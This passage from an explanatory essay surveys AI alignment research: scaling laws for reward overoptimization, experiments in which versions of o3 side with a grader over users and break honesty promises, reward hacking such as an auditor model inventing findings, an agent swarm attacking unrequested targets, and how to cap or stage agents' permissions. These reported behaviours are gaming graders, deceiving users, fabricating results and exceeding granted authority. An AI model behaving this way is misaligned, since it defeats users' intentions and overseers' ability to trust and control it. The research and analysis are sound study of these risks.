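where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-*n* equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The coefficient *α* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *β* how strongly it bends downward.

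With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the true reward changes like this:

| *d* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and returns to zero at *d* = 10, where selection brings no net gain. In general, the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), with a height of *α*²/(4*β*), so halving *β* would double both. The coefficients in this example make the arithmetic easy, but reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. The experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, or a *d* of about 3.2, and with some proxies the true reward had already passed its peak. With reinforcement learning the formula was *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), which also rises and then falls.

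Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will have a true reward 2 points above average, on average, and one that scores 8 points above will have a true reward 4 points above. The true reward rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Something else must go wrong at high scores. Perhaps the features that usually indicate a good answer stop doing so in extreme cases.

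Larger reward models led to higher true reward, and so did more preference data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. *α* and *β* changed smoothly with the reward model's size, so the researchers could predict the peak. They found no equally clean pattern for the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes.

The size of the language model itself mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from it. But the two models had almost the same difference between proxy and true scores, and their true rewards peaked at almost the same *d*. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimize much faster.

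This result may not contradict Pan and colleagues, because the experiments measured different things. Gao and colleagues compared two models, one five times the size of the other, at the same distance from their starting points. Pan and colleagues compared a much wider range of sizes, and their larger agents could find strategies that the smaller ones never reached. A larger model may over-optimize no more than a smaller one at a given distance, yet still be able to move further from its starting point. The size of the reward model has a clearer effect, because a larger one lets developers optimize harder before the true reward falls.

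*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models in these experiments relied more on simple features such as answer length, so using a larger model can help.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

A language model may learn that an automated *grader* scores its work in training, and may start aiming for high scores instead of what its developers intend. This is called reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically whenever the grader gives the intended behaviour a high score.

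In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain programming style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the grader's supposed style, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

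The researchers needed two conflicting preferences because models tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. In a preliminary experiment, one model learned that European law favoured a style and concluded that OpenAI's leaders must favour it too. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

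They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader on programming style. Its preferences between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed little.

The researchers also gave an early and a late version a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

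| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task done roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version could therefore have looked like an improvement in a test where the grader and the developers agreed.

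None of these versions of o3 was the finished product, and the invented documents affected the results in unintended ways. For example, under both beliefs, the early version broke its promise much less often after reading the documents than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

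### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Training can make a model more likely to think about its grader, even though no developer sets out to reward this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and safety groups, tries to explain why such traits become more common. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread.

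A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its main term is

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

where *z* records whether an attempt shows the trait and *w* is how strongly training reinforces that attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader. If training gives those attempts an average weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the trait spreads from 50 to 60 per cent of attempts. If the advantage persists, a trait that starts in 1 per cent of attempts will appear in about 37 per cent after ten rounds.

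The paper demonstrates this with a very simple model rewarded only for the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated with high quality became more common, and one that correlated with poor quality became rarer, although neither affected the reward. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment. Training can reinforce a trick up to 10,000 times, even if it works only in that environment. If the attempts are spread equally across 100 environments, training can reinforce each such trick at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce attention to the grader in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model,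 in which reward-seeking becomes dominant given enough variety, even if it starts out very rare.

This is a problem for developers because variety is also a standard remedy for narrow tricks. In a well-known example that Højmark and colleagues mention, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. Moving the coin would expose that mistake, but a model that worked out each time what the grader would reward would go undetected.

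### Reward hacking in recent models

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four kinds of training game with loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes even though nobody had told them to.

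Newer models still do this outside such games. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the pursuit of good scores for their own sake.

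Penalizing the hacks that a monitor catches can teach a model to use hacks it misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what a model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This also prevented some hacks that the monitor had never caught, though they tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

Sometimes a better objective solves the problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) wanted to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden misbehaviour in other models. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, it learned to make them up. They were able to narrow this specification gap only because they noticed the false findings. They had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and mixed in models without hidden misbehaviour. The small model then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against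 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

### Understanding an intention and acting on it

The best counterargument is that more capable systems are better at working out what people want. A language model can infer that Midas still wants to be able to eat, and that a car stuck on a ramp is useless to its passenger. It can often interpret a badly worded request correctly, so its principal doesn't have to specify everything. This prevents many failures that come from taking instructions literally.

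Good behaviour can also spread in training. OpenAI researchers trained a model on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits, and its behaviour also improved in other areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The Price equation would predict this if the training reinforced a general habit of doing what people want.

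But a model that understands people better will usually understand its grader better too. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, while accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. In the promise experiment, its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict before it broke its word. In these cases the model understood what was intended, so a clearer explanation would probably not have helped.

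A model that understands the intended action will take it when training has rewarded that action, or has at least not rewarded ignoring it. If the grader and the user nearly always agree, a model can learn to follow either, and its later behaviour depends on which one it learned to follow. Training against bad behaviour may not ensure that it follows the user. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

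Both sides can be right about the same model. Suppose that in 100 of every 1,000 tasks the user wants one thing and the grader rewards another. An older model correctly identifies what the user wants in 60 per cent of tasks, and in the conflicts where it does so, it follows the user 70 per cent of the time. A newer model identifies what the user wants in 95 per cent of tasks but follows the user in only 40 per cent of the conflicts where it does so. Assume that a model succeeds whenever it identifies what the user wants and doesn't follow the grader instead.

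| Per 1,000 tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from misunderstanding the user | 400 | 50 |
| Failures from siding with the grader | 18 | 57 |
| All failures | 418 | 107 |

The newer model fails about a quarter as often as the older one, which would delight most users, but it knowingly disregards the user three times as often. An evaluator who counts only failures will miss this. Asking the model separately what the user wanted would help distinguish the two causes, provided it answers honestly.

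## Deciding how much power to give a more capable system

When a company replaces its AI agent with a more capable one, it often also gives the new agent more authority, perhaps by letting it send payments that an employee used to approve. These are separate decisions. If the company upgraded the model but kept the same permissions, accidents would become rarer, provided the new model makes fewer mistakes at the same work. Widening the permissions gives the agent more ways to cause accidents, so the total number could rise or fall, and the company needs to estimate which.

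### What the agent could change

The company should start by listing everything the new permissions would let the agent change, including changes nobody plans to ask for. An agent allowed to edit a customer database to correct addresses can usually also delete customer records. One that can send email can ask an employee to do something the agent isn't permitted to do itself. Since models have sometimes worked around restrictions, the list should be based on what the agent's passwords and software make possible, regardless of its instructions.

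Next to each effect, the company should note whether anyone could undo it, and by when. If backups last 30 days, an employee has 30 days to restore a deleted file. A bank can sometimes recall a payment within hours. The company can change a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked medical record secret again. The list should also cover damage to outsiders, which may never appear in the company's accounts.

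### Testing at the new scale

An agent's record under its old permissions is weak evidence of how it will perform under wider ones. Suppose an agent has handled refunds of up to $50 almost perfectly. If the limit rises to $5,000, a fraudster has a hundred times as much to gain from deceiving it and will try harder. Tests for the higher limit should include people trying to trick the agent out of $5,000. The tests should also run as many copies of the agent as the company plans to use, because a team of agents can behave worse than a single agent.

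In a shadow trial, the agent receives real cases and records what it would do, while employees go on making the decisions. The company can compare the agent's choices with the employees' before letting the agent act, and real cases give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. But a shadow trial can't show how customers or other software would respond to the agent's actions, so the company still needs a small live trial. In both trials, someone should judge the results by what the company wanted, not by a proxy such as the number of closed tickets.

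### A worked case

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, and nobody can undo 5 per cent of those errors. Its owner is considering a better model that makes half as many errors per action, and wants to let it take ten times as many actions. The owner could also pay for better backups and a delay on outgoing payments, so that people could undo all but 0.5 per cent of the errors.

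| Per day | Present agent | Better agent, ten times the actions | The same, with better ways to undo errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Errors | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of errors nobody can undo | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Irreversible errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Errors someone has to repair | 9.5 | 47.5 | 49.75 |

The better agent causes five times as many irreversible errors as the present one, although its error rate is half as high. To keep irreversible errors at 0.5 a day through accuracy alone, its error rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the present agent's. Better ways to undo errors reduce irreversible errors to 0.25 a day, half the present number, but don't reduce the repair work. If each repair takes half an hour, employees now spend about 5 hours a day on repairs and would spend about 25 with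 the better agent.

The last column depends on an estimate of one irreversible error in 400,000 actions, which the owner can't easily confirm by watching the agent. The owner would need to see about 1.2 million actions in a row without an irreversible error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. An agent that matched the estimate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Testing the parts separately is easier. The owner could plant 600 errors in a copy of the system and ask employees to undo them. If the employees undo every one, the share they can't undo is probably below 0.5 per cent, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones.

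### Correlated errors and the cost of refusing

An average of 50 errors a day is much less alarming if the errors are independent, because the daily count will then nearly always be between 30 and 70. If half of them instead come from a flaw that appears on one day in 1,000 and spoils a quarter of that day's actions, the average is still 50, but the bad day has 25,000 extra errors. A month-long trial has a 97 per cent chance of missing the flaw.

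Such a day can also make reversible errors permanent. If employees can repair 100 errors a day and backups last 30 days, they can repair at most 3,000 of the 25,000 errors before the backups expire, unless they find a way to restore them in bulk. The owner can limit the damage by making the agent stop after every 2,000 actions until someone has checked 20 of them at random. If a quarter of the actions are bad and the checker can recognize a bad one, the first check has a 99.7 per cent chance of catching the flaw, by which time the agent will have made about 500 errors. This requires checking 1,000 actions a day, which may be worth paying for only when the possible damage is large.

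Refusing the wider authority would also give up $9,000 a day if each of the 90,000 extra daily actions is worth 10 cents. At $25 per repair, the better agent without the new backups would add $950 in repairs and two irreversible errors a day. Widening its authority would pay if an irreversible error cost less than about $4,000 on average. But even if the average is lower than that, a single error could bankrupt the company, and the people who bear the losses may not be the ones who get the $9,000.

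### Capping, staging, correcting or granting

A *cap* on a system's power is the right choice when the system could plausibly cause harm that the owner or other people couldn't recover from, and no practical test could rule that out. For example, an agent should not be able to delete the only copy of a company's records, however good its track record.

*Widening in stages* makes sense when errors show up quickly and people can repair them. The owner in the worked case might go from 10,000 actions a day to 20,000 and then 50,000, and go back a stage if errors exceed a preset limit. Each stage must last long enough for slow effects to appear. This approach also gives the owner repeated trials and time to investigate failures, both of which helped aviation become safer. Staging doesn't help much against the flaw that appears on one day in 1,000.

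*Adding correction* means keeping the wider authority but making errors easier to catch and reverse, as the owner did with backups and payment delays. According to a Gresham College lecture (2026), modern AI needs this because there is no single correct standard for measuring its performance. Verification alone therefore can't make it safe, and people also have to filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its behaviour and stay involved in decisions.

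An owner should grant the authority outright only if the agent does well at the new scale and everyone who would bear the remaining losses could tolerate them. The decision can differ for each permission, so a company might let its agent correct addresses freely, raise its refund limit in stages, and require a person to approve every deletion. A high success rate isn't enough to justify granting every permission at once, because agents' accuracy has improved faster than their reliability.

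### Limiting power more than capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more emphasis on limiting the power people give AI than on limiting its capability. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. On this view, a hospital could use the most capable model available to suggest treatments, as long as a doctor decides which ones patients get.

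The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against restricting capability, partly on the grounds that restrictions won't last. It points out that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that relied on keeping dangerous capabilities scarce could lose its whole defence to one breakthrough that made training cheaper. Restrictions also block good uses. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later made online banking possible.

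Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, companies that sell synthetic biological materials could screen orders more carefully, and schools and hospitals could get help finding their own security flaws. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires many agencies and organizations to act together, and that the US government is not good at this. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warned that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power, making society less resilient.

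In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep growing quickly and treat alignment as only one of many defences. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to making the status quo a goal in itself. One of their examples is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

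Limiting power is a sensible default for most businesses, which can choose an agent's permissions but not how capable the next model will be. Such limits are less reliable when the system can get power that nobody gave it. A model that is good at finding security flaws can do more than its permissions allow, so power can't be regulated separately from capability, and the limits have to hold even if the model tries to get past them.

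### Slowing down enough to steer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow the growth of AI capability. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The incident hurt no one, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could cause a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet. In this scenario, the AI can affect more of the world while the share of its effects that are unintended stays the same.

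Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. The developer could still test it, so the proposal is a form of staging that temporarily withholds one especially consequential power.

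Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Two groups of researchers have estimated how much difference waiting periods would make.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
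|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and he generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model.

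Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the year or two he hoped for. A straight line through their two estimates suggests that gaining an extra year would require a wait of about six months. Amodei's plan would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, so it could in principle gain that year.

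Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay achieves even less by this measure. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low because Anthropic's other research continues. But the delay's value also depends on how much it improved control over the models. Amodei said it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If that work made the models much easier to control, the work may have been worth far more than a three-day postponement. The number of issues doesn't show whether it did, since many of them could have been trivial.

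Other critics want AI development to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after seeing the 14-day pledge he thought 85 was closer. Slowing down helps a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake in time, so the disagreement is partly about how much warning developers will get from their tests. Anthropic's tests have missed serious problems before.

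Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland answers that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Both therefore think that rivals' behavior limits how slowly a careful developer can go, but Lifland puts much more weight on changing that behavior.

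### Humanity as the actor

The same questions apply to humanity as a whole. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint has argued that people should worry about AI even if it never has goals of its own. Every powerful system so far, from courts to search engines, has needed people to run it. AI may change that, and human power could then grow very quickly, because engineers can keep improving machines in ways they can't improve people. Flint points out that humanity has gained enormous power over the past few thousand years and now faces more existential risk (the risk of extinction or a permanently ruined future). He thinks people use their power unreliably because they coordinate badly, and that by default, more power will make this unreliability more dangerous.

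A critic objected that history doesn't support the trend. The critic argued that no technology threatened humanity's survival before 1945, and that the only candidates since then, nuclear and biological weapons, are too few to establish a general rule. Most technologies, in the critic's view, reduce the risk by helping people survive events like a meteor impact. Michael Faraday's work on electricity contributed to existential risk only if AI turns out to be an existential risk, so using it as evidence that AI is one would be circular. Flint replied that there are no past existential catastrophes to count, and that the right measure is how close humanity has come to danger.

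The critic is right that one or two examples don't establish a trend. But technology could reduce most dangers and still raise the chance of extinction, because the natural chance is so low. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, which suggests that the yearly risk from natural causes is below about 1 in 100,000. (The true risk could be higher, since nobody would be here to make the estimate if humanity had died out.) If human inventions add a yearly risk of even 1 in 10,000, they add at least ten times the risk they could remove by eliminating every natural threat. We can't tell from history whether AI adds that much, so we have to argue it from what AI can do.

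### More power for society, less for people

Human societies could also become more capable while the people in them lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A state that neglects its citizens or a company that can't attract workers eventually suffers for it. If AI does the work instead, strikes lose their force, workers have less to spend, and a government that taxes AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

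Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays workers 60 of them. AI then raises production to 1,000, but workers' share falls to 6 per cent. They still get 60 units, so they can buy as much as before, but they direct only 6 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, and warn that rapid growth could hide it. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy, the same 60 units might no longer cover workers' basic needs, which would be *absolute* disempowerment.

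This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, because people may give AI power even when they would collectively prefer not to. A law that applied the same limits to every competitor would weaken this competitive pressure, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to oppose it.

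The weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the assumption that influence depends so heavily on work. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing wages. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, which supports the argument. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions. That suggests people should secure their influence before they stop being necessary.

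A company that widens an AI agent's authority one permission at a time could miss this kind of loss. It might let the agent handle invoices, then choose suppliers, then hire staff, and find each change easy to reverse at the time. But if the employees who used to do the work leave, and nobody trains replacements because the jobs seem likely to disappear, the company can no longer take the work back. Its list of irreversible effects should include the loss of people who could do the job without the agent.
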